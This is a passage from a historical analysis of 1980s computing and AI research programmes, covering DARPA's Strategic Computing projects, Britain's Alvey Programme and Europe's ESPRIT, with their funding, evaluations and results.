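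On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best performance, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven", and said that much of the work was "shopping" for existing techniques. Kanade's university was developing its own vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but the testing record supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the yearly targets and kept the vehicle as a test bed. Few researchers came to use it, and many of those interested wanted only to collect pictures from its sensors and take them home.

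The first phase of the Autonomous Land Vehicle project had cost over $13 million, and the test bed alone would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and little interest in paying for one. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

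### NavLab after the cancellation

Carnegie Mellon offered in May 1985 to build two self-driving vans for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the plan to one van, NavLab, which the researchers were testing by early 1986. At first it moved at ten centimetres per second. Unlike Martin Marietta's vehicle, it had no schedule of public demonstrations to meet, and its designers made room on board for graduate students as well as computers. The students could drive it to a test site themselves, switch on the software and watch what went wrong.

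NavLab outlasted the project it was supposed to serve. The university built NavLab II from a military truck, with money from a later DARPA programme that the Army helped to fund. It drove at up to 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour on a highway and used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely ignored. By 1995 there were five NavLab vehicles, including a Honda controlled by a notebook computer.

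This was well above the 60 km/h in the 1983 plan, but it was on a highway. In 1991 the researchers still held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone open country. Fast off-road driving remained a research problem for decades. AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* describes RACER, a more recent DARPA programme to develop software that can drive across rough ground fast enough to keep up with crewed military vehicles. The planners of 1983 were right that computers could learn to drive, but they were wrong about when it would happen and had funded other methods.

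### The Pilot's Associate and naval Battle Management

The Pilot's Associate had to work very quickly, but it needed no vision system. DARPA's contractors divided the job among five expert systems, which covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft. The companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

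In March 1988 Lockheed's system handled a simulated flight. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the mission changed, recommended evasive action and released flares. The computers took 180 minutes to process the 30-minute flight. The planners had expected this, and intended to move the programs to parallel computers around 1990. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data, and the Air Force began preparing a version for real aircraft. The project ended around 1991 without producing that version, although later systems reused some of its components and methods.

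Battle Management did better, partly because its developers worked close to its users. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, they set up a test room that received the same data as the real command centre but could not affect operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The Navy also set the requirements itself, whereas DARPA had to guess what the Army might want from a land vehicle. One of the five planned expert systems tracked which ships were ready and helped to allocate them, and another compared American and hostile forces. Roland and Shiman judge Battle Management the most successful of the three original military projects.

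The task was also easier to define than the land vehicle's. A ship's readiness reports consist of words and numbers, and a staff planner can wait a few minutes for an answer. The land vehicle lacked the necessary technology as well as a customer, so the project doesn't show that closer contact with users would have made the vehicle succeed.

A second naval system, for use aboard ship, continued earlier work by Allen Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon on software for running an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked Newell how much AI the earlier software contained, he answered "none". He thought a program stopped being AI once people put it to use. By that definition AI could never have a practical success, so anyone counting its successes needs a different definition.

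### The search for a general expert system

Buyers of the expert-system shells on sale in 1983 had to supply their own rules, and MYCIN's designers had needed twenty person-years to write 475 of them. DARPA wanted a much more capable shell that could serve all three military projects, so that their engineers would only have to supply the knowledge.

DARPA hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two small Californian companies that Feigenbaum had co-founded, to build expert-system software. IntelliCorp's program was supposed to plan, compare hypothetical situations, explain its conclusions and revise them when facts changed, while Teknowledge's was supposed to reason with uncertain information and let separate expert systems work together. Researchers had written programs that did some of these things, but nobody had combined all of them in one product.

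This was hard because different programs need different kinds of reasoning. The gardener's program needs only rules that are always true, and it has no time limit. A pilot's assistant has to weigh doubtful sensor readings before a missile arrives, and a fleet planner has to compare several possible futures. A shell that supports all three has to store knowledge in a form that suits every method of reasoning, and any one user won't need most of its code.

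Teknowledge delivered its shell late and could not sell it. The company had written it in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted programs in C, and DARPA's second contract did not cover translating it. At IntelliCorp, the researcher in charge left in October 1987. His colleagues each kept working on their own part of the problem, and the parts did not fit together. Both companies went back to building systems for one customer at a time.

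Jacob Schwartz, who cut the funding for this work, had argued in 1987 that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks rather than any general principle of intelligence. His predecessor, Saul Amarel, was much friendlier to AI but also thought there was no universal mechanism for solving problems. Schwartz's cuts make it impossible to know what either company would have achieved with full funding. But both had fallen behind before the money ran out, and custom-built expert systems kept improving without a general shell.

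### Did DART repay the money spent on AI?

The best-known of these narrower programs is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped the American military plan the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1991. In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war to justify everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing, but they do not say who made the claim. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook attributes a stronger claim to DARPA, that DART more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

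The source is therefore the agency that had spent the money, at a time when it needed successes. Victor Reis, who was at the agency from 1989 to 1991, recalled in the interview *DARPA Director Victor Reis* (2007) that the big issue after the Cold War was what to do with DARPA at all.

The weaker version of the claim is at least possible. Strategic Computing roughly tripled DARPA's annual AI budget, from $14 million to $44 million. Ten years at the higher figure would total $440 million, and better planning might save that much when an army moves several hundred thousand people and their equipment across the world. But testing the claim requires an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost without DART, and neither version includes one. Even a correct figure would be little evidence about the rest of the portfolio, since DART did not depend on self-driving vehicles or computer vision.

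### Speech recognition and shared tests

DARPA had ended its first speech programme in 1976, but by the early 1980s researchers had learned that the sounds of speech were easier to analyse than they had thought. They reduced spoken English to 48 basic sounds plus silence and used hidden Markov models to estimate which sounds a speaker had made.

The programs could not tell "right" from "write" by sound alone, so they also used statistics about which words follow one another. If "right" follows "turn" 200 times in a collection of recorded sentences and "write" follows it once, the program rates "turn right" as 200 times as likely as "turn write". Nobody has to write a rule about driving directions, and more recordings improve the estimates.

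The October plan called for a system by 1988 that could recognise 1,000 words and adapt to each speaker. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words with over 90% accuracy as fast as people spoke them. By 1989 the university's Sphinx system recognised continuous speech with 94% accuracy on a vocabulary of that size, without training for each speaker. As with Harpy in 1976, the score depended on a grammar that limited which words could follow which. By the end of Strategic Computing, researchers were running 10,000-word systems, and the armed forces and private companies were adapting them. These systems worked in moderate noise, but the plan's other goal, recognising speech in a fighter cockpit at up to 115 decibels, was harder.

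Shared tests helped speech recognition improve. Groups using different methods worked on the same recorded sentences, mostly questions and commands about naval ships, and the National Bureau of Standards scored their results. A group could see within months that a rival's method worked better and adopt it. Vision researchers mostly tested their programs on their own vehicles and roads, so a good result might have been due as much to the weather as to the software. Speech was also easier to test this way because English has a limited set of sounds and every sentence has a correct transcript, whereas a picture of open country has no equivalent. Better tests might have shown sooner which vision methods failed, but they would not have produced one that worked.

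### Parallel computers that worked but were hard to use

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT for AI, and his company, Thinking Machines, built it with DARPA's support. Its full version had 65,536 very simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at the same time on different data. For example, it could brighten a picture of 256 by 256 points by giving each point its own processor and changing every point at once. Scientists used the same approach to simulate flowing air or water as millions of particles.

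The company finished a quarter-size prototype in May 1985 and the full machine by the end of that year, both ahead of schedule. The individual chips were slow and cheap, so little could go wrong. The engineering firm BBN planned a rival machine, the Monarch, that would connect as many as 65,000 much more powerful processors, each able to follow its own instructions. Almost every major part had to be new. BBN changed the design midway, costs rose, and the chips it needed came late. It dropped the project in 1989.

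Programmers could use familiar languages on the Connection Machine, and it worked well for problems that could be split into thousands of identical steps. Many problems can't be split this way because some steps have to wait for the results of others. One student said the road to programming such machines was "littered with the bodies of graduate students". Thinking Machines sold between 125 and 150 machines, only about a tenth of them to commercial customers. Many seem to have stood idle for lack of software. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

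DARPA's other favourite was Touchstone, a series of parallel computers that Intel built around its own microprocessors. Intel had a large business outside DARPA, so it could survive a disappointing machine. In the early 1990s the two companies held about two-thirds of the market for computers with very large numbers of processors, and competitors complained that DARPA had favoured them. In its 1993 review, the General Accounting Office said the software for such machines was still "too primitive" to make them useful.

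Roland and Shiman nevertheless count parallel computing among the programme's clearest achievements, and they compare it with a National Security Agency (NSA) project from about the same time. The NSA tried to buy a supercomputer a thousand times as fast as the best Cray. It specified what it wanted in growing detail and planned to choose one design from several competitors. Some of the contracts took two years to put in place, the technology advanced in the meantime, and the agency gave up in 1988 without a machine. DARPA supported several designs, let most of them fail and expanded the ones that worked. Two programmes are too few to prove that one method is better, but the NSA's experience makes it harder to argue that parallel computers would have been developed under any plan.

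### MOSIS, the shared chip service

MOSIS was a service that made experimental chips for researchers. University groups sent in their designs electronically, and MOSIS combined them on one silicon wafer. It then had a commercial factory make the wafer and sent the finished chips back to the groups. Because the groups shared the cost, each would pay $1,000 for a hypothetical $50,000 production run carrying fifty designs. This let students design a chip, test it and learn from their mistakes, which had previously been practical mainly at large companies.

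Kahn had funded MOSIS before Strategic Computing began, so the programme deserves credit for keeping it going but not for starting it. The service was years late in offering chips with features smaller than three microns, which was one of the delays that hurt the Monarch. It also fitted badly into DARPA, which prefers to start projects and hand them over, because no private buyer could run it at a profit. DARPA quietly went on supporting it as a public good. The chips went to particular users, but companies that had never paid for the service also benefited from the larger pool of trained designers, which is a standard reason for public funding.

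### Why the parts did not make a system

Part of the explanation is that a product that depends on several new technologies fails if any one of them isn't ready. If a self-driving vehicle needs five, and each independently has a 70% chance of being ready in time, three or four will be ready on average. The probability that all five are ready is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A research programme can therefore succeed with most of its parts and still probably fail to deliver the product. MOSIS and Sphinx were useful by themselves, but the land vehicle was not much use without vision, however good its route planning was.

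The parts also had to work together. DARPA's contractors used different computers, languages and conventions, and university researchers had little reason to spend months adapting a program for someone else's machine. Carnegie Mellon, which was supposed to combine the work of about a dozen vision contractors, soon decided it was easier to write its own programs, because those from other laboratories were hard to connect and tended to fail outdoors. Robert Simpson, the DARPA manager in charge, considered making further funding depend on cooperation but decided against it.

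Roland and Shiman put most weight on this failure to connect the parts. To fix it, Amarel would have let one contractor build each complete system. NavLab comes close to testing that idea, since one university controlled the vehicle, the software and the pace of the work. It made steadier progress than Martin Marietta's vehicle, but the same group still had no general vision system in 1991. Better organisation would therefore probably have produced a better road vehicle by 1988, but not the machine DARPA had promised.

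The Good Science Project points out that DARPA had made promises to Congress and so could not realistically have waited until vision programs worked on several kinds of road before building a vehicle.

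## Britain's Alvey Programme and Europe's ESPRIT

Britain and the European Community responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project by paying rival firms and universities to work together on pre-competitive research, which the firms would share before each developed its own products. Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 and cost £350 million. The first five-year phase of ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, began in 1984. Both programmes steered research mainly through grant conditions. Neither promised a machine, whereas DARPA had promised Congress a self-driving vehicle.

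### From Tokyo to the Alvey report

In October 1981 a British mission attended the Tokyo conference at which Japan presented its plans. The mission gave urgency to ideas that were already circulating in Britain. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a doctoral thesis based on 61 interviews, traces the programme's origins both to Tokyo and to the Swindon headquarters of the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), the successor to the council that had commissioned the Lighthill report. By 1981 a group of leading AI academics wanted to rehabilitate their subject. Luke Georghiou, one of the programme's official evaluators, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that they called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS) to avoid a name that Lighthill had tainted.

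A workshop at Abingdon drew up a proposed programme in January 1982, and within a few months the government had set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. Alvey wanted to start from the market and make something like a business case. He "flogged that for about an hour" at the first meeting, then gave up and agreed to discuss technologies. The committee apparently settled in that hour the choice between technology push and demand pull, which Kahn and Cooper had fought over for about a year. The quotation comes from a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. Nicholas Ostler, who had just spent two years as an official in the government office that took over from Alvey's, reviewed the memoir in *The Alvey Programme* (1990).

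The Alvey committee chose four "enabling technologies": very large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with very many elements; software engineering, or better methods of writing large programs; the "man-machine interface", which included speech, images and displays; and intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS). It reported in September 1982 and recommended spending £350 million over five years.

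Lord Flowers, who had asked Lighthill for his report as head of the research council, was an early critic. In a House of Lords debate in January 1984, he welcomed the programme but called its reliance on technology push its greatest deficiency (Hansard, 1984). He also regretted that it left out the management of large databases and gave little attention to declarative languages such as Prolog. He said British university groups were ahead of Japan in those languages but would not stay ahead without support.

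The programme's directorate did try to show what the research was for by backing a few large "demonstrators". The computer firm ICL led one to help the public deal with social security rules, and the electronics company GEC led another to turn a design concept into a finished product with little human help. Flowers welcomed these but doubted that a demonstration would persuade ordinary businesses to invest.

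### Why an opponent of picking winners agreed

Keith Joseph, Margaret Thatcher's first industry secretary, had argued in opposition that governments could not identify winners in advance, that winners did not need public money, and that losers wasted it. By 1982 he was in a cabinet that had to consider spending hundreds of millions of pounds, mostly on large electronics companies.

Government policy had already softened. High interest rates and a strong pound had angered manufacturers, unemployment was rising sharply, and in 1980 the government had begun to talk of "constructive intervention". Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, believed in it. The companies had also asked for the Alvey inquiry. When Patrick Jenkin, Joseph's successor at the industry department, announced the programme in April 1983, he said the task was beyond any single enterprise (Hansard, 1983).

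Pre-competitive research also suited Thatcher's ministers because it stopped short of products. They could say they were building knowledge for a whole industry and leaving companies to compete in using it. This was only partly true, since the programme still favoured four technologies and the firms that worked on them. Georghiou thinks the government's aversion to anything "near market" confined Alvey to pre-competitive research. He also repeats an allegation that Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, persuaded Thatcher to back the programme against her instincts. This is hearsay, although GEC did stand to gain from the programme.

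The programme cost the Treasury less than it appeared to, because ministers could fund most of this national response to Japan by redirecting money. Jenkin said the public share would not add to the departments' existing allocations over the planning period, and the VLSI work grew out of a programme the Ministry of Defence had already planned.

Ostler questioned the reasoning behind the response. Jenkin had promised British industry "secure access" to new technology, but nobody had suggested that foreign companies would refuse to sell it. British consumers could buy Japanese or American products, and skilled researchers could work for foreign employers. Ostler thought those with most to lose were the managers and shareholders of British firms, and a government that wanted influence over industry. He also considered a stronger defence, that Britain had very good computer scientists and was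 likely to waste their talent.

### Who paid and who decided

| Source of money | £ million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Industry | 110 | Research in companies |
| SERC | 50 | Research in universities |
| Ministry of Defence | 40 | Research important to future defence industry |
| Companies | 150 | Their half of the cost of work in industry |
| Total | 350 | |

Alvey's committee wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects and half the cost of the rest. Jenkin set a single rate of 50% because he thought companies that paid only a tenth might do research for its own sake. The decision saved about £34 million, which implies that the committee wanted the higher rate for roughly £85 million of work.

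The grant rate affects which projects go ahead. Suppose a firm is considering a £1 million project. If it expects to earn £1.2 million, it will do the work without a grant. If it expects £700,000, it will need the state to pay half, and if it expects £300,000, it will need the 90% rate. The lower rate excluded projects that companies hardly valued, as Jenkin intended, but those were also the projects they were least likely to do on their own. Firms also had to share know-how with their partners and license results to others on reasonable terms. The Liberal peer Lord Avebury warned that this would put companies off, since they would pay half the cost and then spread the rewards across the industry.

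Oakley, previously SERC's secretary, ran the programme from a new directorate in the Department of Industry. A board of industrialists supervised his staff, some of whom came from companies and universities. Thatcher had wanted a small staff and a small steering committee, but Keliher found that members of the directorate deliberately and successfully undermined that decision.

Keliher mainly criticised the government for letting industry write industrial policy. Officials had the money but lacked the technical knowledge of the companies, which ran the major projects and dominated the directorate. The Alvey report set few clear objectives, so large defence and telecommunications firms could bend the plans towards their own short-term needs. The minister Geoffrey Pattie told Parliament that by December 1984 most of the 50 or so participating firms had both civil and defence interests (Hansard,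 1984). Flowers had warned that year that having so many defence staff run the VLSI work could lead the programme to misjudge commercial demand.

The chip research provoked the most anger. Between 1983 and 1987 the government spent more than £70 million on chips designed for specific uses. A spokesman for a leading software company told Keliher that the "electronics mafia" was "ripping off the public purse". A senior government technologist replied that this was "bollocks". It is hard to tell from the spending alone who was right, because defence firms made up much of Britain's chip industry. But a firm that helps to choose the research will naturally choose what it already does, so the public money is less likely to change anything.

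### British computers and missing graduates

Oakley's directorate bought British computers in bulk. Shared equipment was supposed to help projects exchange work, and the orders would support a British manufacturer. The directorate chose the Series 63, a new, untried machine from GEC. Oakley later called the purchase "an expensive mistake". Aaron Sloman, an AI professor at Sussex, complained in 1986 that it had diverted highly skilled people from advanced research to basic programming. Georghiou mentions a project delayed by a similar obligation to use a British computer, which someone compared to a Trabant and its American rival to a Ferrari.

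By Oakley's account, the IKBS researchers suffered more than the software engineers, but he never worked out how much money or time was lost. The government was trying to use one purchase to meet the needs of both researchers, who required the best available tools, and the domestic supplier, which needed customers for a machine that was not yet good enough.

A shortage of people did more lasting harm. Alvey's committee had recommended measures to produce 780 more computing graduates. When Avebury asked about this in April 1983, the minister in the Lords, Lord Trefgarne, offered to take advice and write to him. The government later paid for some new lecturers and student places, but Flowers thought Britain needed to educate and employ at least twice as many graduates over the next five years.

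The shortage persisted throughout the programme, according to the history of Alvey in the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* (2018). Oakley said that many of the research assistants came from abroad and went home when their contracts ended. Others probably left for better-paid jobs in industry, but nobody collected the figures. The committee also cites the historian Marie Hicks, who argues that Britain created much of its own labour problem by passing over the women who had dominated computing work after the war.

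### What the evaluators found

The Alvey directorate announced its first major project in April 1984 and had committed £150 million to 198 projects in 115 firms by the end of 1986. The National Audit Office published *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, a value-for-money audit for Parliament, in March 1988. The last of the 198 projects had been running for little more than a year by then, so it was too early to know whether the research would lead to any products.

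The main evaluation took much longer. Research units at the universities of Sussex and Manchester followed the programme from 1983 to 1990, observing it as it ran so that they did not have to reconstruct events afterwards. The department and the research council that had funded Alvey also commissioned the evaluation. Guy (1991), in *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*, presented the final results with several colleagues. The evaluators considered three kinds of objective:

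- The technological objectives were largely met, though this rested partly on the opinion of the participants, who had reasons to think so. IKBS achieved less than the other areas.
- The structural objectives, to enlarge and connect a weak and fragmented research community, were also met to a considerable extent. More than 5,000 people took part, but no important new research centre emerged.
- The strategic objective, to make British industry more competitive, was not met.

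Britain's trade deficit in information technology is weak evidence about Alvey's effect, because it grew too early for the programme's research to have prevented it. The deficit was £300 million in 1980, and the programme's directors expected it to reach £1 billion by 1990. It passed that level in 1984, the year the first major project started. The evaluators had better evidence in how firms used their research results. Companies changed strategy and left their partners without a route to market, managed the step from research to production badly, and were short of capital. Academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners.

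Ostler was blunter about the first three technologies, while the evaluators assessed the fourth:

| Technology | Assessment around 1990 |
|---|---|
| VLSI | Britain had less of a chip industry than at the start |
| Software engineering | Researchers were no closer to methods that industry could adopt |
| Man-machine interface | Speech, images and displays were still a "ragbag" with little in common |
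| IKBS | University research was stronger and firms had new skills, but few firms could or would use the results |

Ostler and the evaluators could both be right, because a project can meet its research targets without changing how any company works. A government that sets targets only for pre-competitive research can therefore fund successful projects and still not get the industry it wanted.

Georghiou now sees some long-term benefits, but his examples are weak. He calls the Racal demonstrator on mobile information systems an important step towards Vodafone, the mobile phone service that Racal launched in 1985. But Racal had won its network licence in 1982, and the demonstrator was still a study in November 1983. He also points out that a quarter of a century later Microsoft was using object-oriented programming, a way of organising programs that was one of Alvey's subjects. But the method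 began in Norway in the 1960s and had many supporters elsewhere.

### Oakley's argument

Oakley, who directed Alvey until 1987, came to think that it had tried to do too much with research alone. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he credited the programme with better links between firms and universities, a pool of skilled people and new techniques in industry. But it had not yet led to many successful products. He argued that research grants can build a high-technology industry only where companies have good reason to invest in the work that follows. Years of high interest rates had discouraged British companies from doing so. He thought a government could help through economic and tax policy, communications networks and education.

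Interest rates matter because the returns from research come late. A company that expects £1 million in ten years should value it at about £610,000 today if the interest rate is 5%, but only about £320,000 if it is 12%. A grant for the first stage of research does not reduce this discount on everything that comes after.

Oakley was unusually willing to blame himself, even though a former director has an obvious interest in blaming the economy. Ostler listed Oakley's regrets about chip design tools, display technology, project management and the amount spent on VLSI. The official evaluators reached a similar conclusion and recommended involving users earlier, pressing firms to plan how they would exploit their research, and finding "patient" capital from investors who would wait for a return.

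In 1984, Flowers had proposed supplying that capital through a government fund for long-term uses of information technology. Investors would be able to draw on it if they put in an equal sum of their own. He thought that without the fund, they would want a return in about four years.

Finding buyers might not have solved the problem either. British Telecom was already a large customer for optical fibre systems, and its orders led British companies to invest in making them. Flowers reported that Britain had more working fibre systems per person than the United States or Japan but exported very few. Japan had fewer systems at home but more production capacity. Even a guaranteed customer had not made British companies major exporters, so the conditions Oakley listed as missing were probably necessary but not sufficient.

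### Why Alvey had no full successor

The programme's directors assumed from early on that a second five years would follow, and designed some of the work to last ten. Ministers and company leaders saw it as a single five-year stimulus. It is not clear how the two sides came to hold such different views, but ministers therefore looked for results after five years, halfway through a ten-year plan they had never approved.

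In 1986 a committee under the industrialist Austin Bide proposed following Alvey with a programme of about $1.5 billion that put much more emphasis on applications. The state would pay about a quarter of the cost of applications and more than half that of research, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. The emphasis on applications answered the criticism that Alvey had ignored users, but it also moved the work closer to the market, where Thatcher's ministers least wanted to spend.

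The government turned the proposal down in 1988. Timothy Walker, who ran what remained of the work, gave the best argument for stopping. Alvey had set out to remove barriers to collaboration. If it had failed, he argued, trying again would not help, and if it had succeeded, "what else are you going to do?" This argument is sound if the only barrier was unfamiliarity, so that firms needed just one good experience of working together. It fails if collaboration stays expensive, or if some of the benefits go to firms that have not paid for them, because either would be a reason to continue support.

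In April 1988 the minister John Butcher confirmed that Alvey would have no follow-up programme as such, only about £84 million over five years to continue some of its initiatives (Hansard (1988)). Ostler wrote that the government had cut 90% of the money for collaboration within Britain, but his own figures, £200 million over five years and then less than £60 million over three, suggest that annual funding fell by somewhat more than half. That was still a severe cut for researchers who had organised their work around the programme. Ostler pointed out that the government had created a research community under one system of funding and then expected the market to support it.

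Ministers presented ESPRIT as the replacement, although they had opposed its second-phase budget. That opposition had left the future of 3,000 researchers and 200 projects uncertain for a year, according to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*. The Labour MP Jeremy Bray told Butcher that relying on ESPRIT left a gap, because British firms needed support at home to apply what they learned in European projects.

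*The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), based on 80 interviews, attributes such inconsistency to civil servants competing for budgets and responsibilities. This competition affected British policy whenever ministers failed to set clear objectives or supervise the work. If Ringrose is right, the move from Alvey to Europe resulted more from several departments defending their budgets than from a considered choice between two ways of steering research.

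### How ESPRIT worked

Europe had a trade surplus in information technology in 1975 but a deficit of about $9 billion by 1983. The European commissioner for industry, Étienne Davignon, brought together the heads of twelve large electronics firms, including GEC, ICL and Plessey from Britain, to plan a response. In February 1984 Baker welcomed the companies' part in the detailed planning and put ESPRIT's proposed cost at £850 million, half of it from the Community (Hansard, 1984). Ringrose puts the programme's cost over ten years at 4.7 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account and the forerunner of the euro.

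The European Commission drew up a work programme every year and invited bids. It normally paid half the cost of a project, and each project needed at least two independent companies from different member states, according to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. GEC could therefore bid with Siemens of Germany, but not with Plessey, another British company, as its only partner. The rule made companies look for partners abroad, even if the best partner was in their own country.

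ESPRIT also handled contracts better than Alvey. Oakley's staff had wrongly assumed that firms knew how to draw up agreements with one another, and many projects started late. ESPRIT used standard contracts that gave all participants rights in the results, and Alvey's evaluators recommended that later British programmes copy them.

The programme covered microelectronics, software and "advanced information processing", as well as two fields closer to users, office systems and computer-controlled manufacturing. The Commission described advanced information processing as a move from processing data to processing knowledge, which it considered the key to the next generation of computers. The Japanese planners used very similar language.

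Japan had more influence on how Europeans organised research than on what they built. ICOT's engineers had come from rival firms, and both European programmes also made rivals work together, but neither copied ICOT's single laboratory. Alvey's planners thought that distances in Britain were short enough to do without one, that academics had to stay near their students, and that firms would find it harder to use results developed elsewhere. The nearest equivalent was the European Computer-Industry Research Centre, which Bull, ICL and Siemens founded in Munich in 1984. The centre's engineers built the KCM Prolog machine.

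Georghiou regards Alvey as a template for ESPRIT, and traces ESPRIT's project structures to Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme of 2014–2020. The first claim is harder to accept than the second, because when Trefgarne announced Alvey in the Lords in April 1983, he said British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT, so European officials had worked out much of their scheme before Alvey had any projects to copy.

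### What ESPRIT's reviewers found

In 1986 an official review board concluded that ESPRIT was well established and progressing faster than expected, and the Council of the European Communities (1988) cited this judgement when it approved the second phase. But the programme was only two years old when the board reviewed it. The board could see that companies had formed partnerships and started work, but not whether they could sell the results, which is much harder.

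Later reviewers were harsher. By 1990, some critics were suggesting that ESPRIT had held back European competitiveness (Tech Monitor, 1990). In the early 1990s, a board chaired by a former Philips director, with members from Fiat, IBM and Daimler-Benz, recommended ending ESPRIT and two related programmes and starting new ones, though it did not dispute that some of the projects were valuable. According to CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*, Commission vice-president Martin Bangemann promised stronger demand pull and clearer links to possible applications.

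The European Court of Auditors found that ESPRIT planned and carried out projects too slowly for such a fast-moving industry. According to Tech Monitor, the court acknowledged some "remarkable successes" but found that many participants had given too little thought to whether anyone would buy the results.

ESPRIT was designed with more attention to users than Alvey, but its auditors still considered its results poorly exploited. This complicates the House of Lords committee's comparison of the two programmes. The committee praised ESPRIT for involving users, revising its plans every year and helping companies to adopt new technology, and suggested that Britain could have benefited from doing the same. Its account relies heavily on the Commission's own descriptions, but ESPRIT did have these features, and in the early 1990s a fifth of its money went towards connecting research with its use.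 In the second half of the 1990s the Commission shifted more of its effort from helping suppliers develop technology to getting other industries to adopt it, as CORDIS's *ESPRIT programme monitoring, assessment and evaluation* describes.

### What would have happened without the money

Bill Fawcett, who directed Alvey's VLSI work, said that if the programme paid GEC and Plessey for things they would not otherwise do, either Alvey or the companies had "got something wrong". He also asked whom else he could support, since they were the firms in that business. His first point is too pessimistic. A company may sensibly refuse to pay for research that is worth £2 million to the whole industry but only £400,000 to itself, and a grant can then make everyone better off. But this applies only if the company wouldn't have done the work anyway, and nobody measured how often grants funded such work.

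Much of Alvey's public money also came from existing budgets, so the right comparison is with what the three departments would otherwise have funded, which probably included some of the same research. The Ministry of Defence would presumably have gone ahead with its chip programme. University projects that brought together companies and academics from different places, and had no other obvious sponsor, are more likely to have depended on Alvey.

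After 1988 the government limited more tightly how much it would pay towards companies' work, and Ostler reported that few firms took up the money. This suggests companies had not been willing to pay for much of the research themselves, so Alvey had probably added to the total. It also suggests the programme had not permanently changed how they behaved. Economists call such changes in the way firms do research "behavioural additionality", and the OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* says evaluators should measure them separately from extra spending. This evidence is indirect and not strong, because high interest rates and the troubles of the big electronics firms could also explain the poor response.

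It is even harder to tell how many partnerships ESPRIT caused. Large European companies were forming international alliances in the 1980s for many reasons, including the plan to create a single European market by 1992. ESPRIT required every project to include partners from different countries, so the number of cross-border projects doesn't measure the programme's effect. A better test would be to count how many of the companies kept working together afterwards at their own expense.

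### Contacts and standards without market share

Participants and critics agreed most readily that Alvey had created useful contacts. Ostler, who was sceptical about almost everything else, accepted that it had brought together people who would not otherwise have met. He called this the "dinner party effect", but said there was no evidence that it had made companies adopt new technology any sooner. Small firms gained less. At least 50 of the participants were small or medium-sized firms, and several acquired useful technology cheaply, but managing a joint project cost much the same whatever its size. Many of these firms became subcontractors to larger companies.

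Collaboration had a clearer advantage in setting standards. According to CORDIS's *ESPRIT report 1993/94*, ESPRIT's manufacturing projects made major contributions to STEP, an international standard for exchanging product designs between different computer programs. No company could have done this alone, because a common format is useful only if rivals adopt it too. The requirement to involve several firms therefore helped here, though in ordinary research projects it was often just an extra burden.

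The companies at the centre of both programmes continued to lose ground. GEC and Siemens took over Plessey in 1989. A year later Fujitsu, one of the Japanese firms behind ICOT, bought 80% of ICL. After about a decade of ESPRIT, Europe accounted for 34% of the world market for integrated circuits but supplied only 9% itself, according to the auditors' report as summarised by Tech Monitor. Europe might have supplied even less without the programme.

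The sums were also small for such a goal. ESPRIT averaged 470 million ECU a year, or roughly 0.2% of the $300 billion of information technology produced worldwide in 1984. Companies would have had to spend far more of their own money on factories, products and sales to turn joint research into a larger share of that market, and neither programme required them to.

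## What the 1980s programmes have in common and where they differ

All four programmes funded computers that would reason with knowledge, and relied heavily on large, established companies. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors in software and AI were established defence firms, according to the National Research Council.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey | ESPRIT |
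|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Parallel computers that reason with knowledge | Machine intelligence, shown in three military products | A more competitive British industry | A more competitive European industry |
| Public money per year, in 2025 prices | $85 million | $270 million | $175 million | $700 million |
| Who chose the technical route | Fuchi and his colleagues, after a committee's plan | DARPA's managers, advised by researchers they funded | A committee and a directorate in which large firms had most influence | The European Commission, with twelve large firms |
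| Who did the work | Engineers on loan to one institute, and manufacturers | Universities and companies | Joint teams from British firms and universities | Joint teams from at least two member states |
| Openness | Free software, but few foreign researchers | Open publication of most university work | Partners shared results and licensed them to others | Partners shared rights in the results |
| Main result | Working parallel machines and trained engineers | Speech recognition, parallel computers and a larger chip service | Links between firms and universities | Cross-border partnerships and some shared standards |
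| Fate | Ended in 1993, with two years of follow-on work | Absorbed into high-performance computing | No full successor | Continued in revised form through the 1990s |

### What the money amounts to

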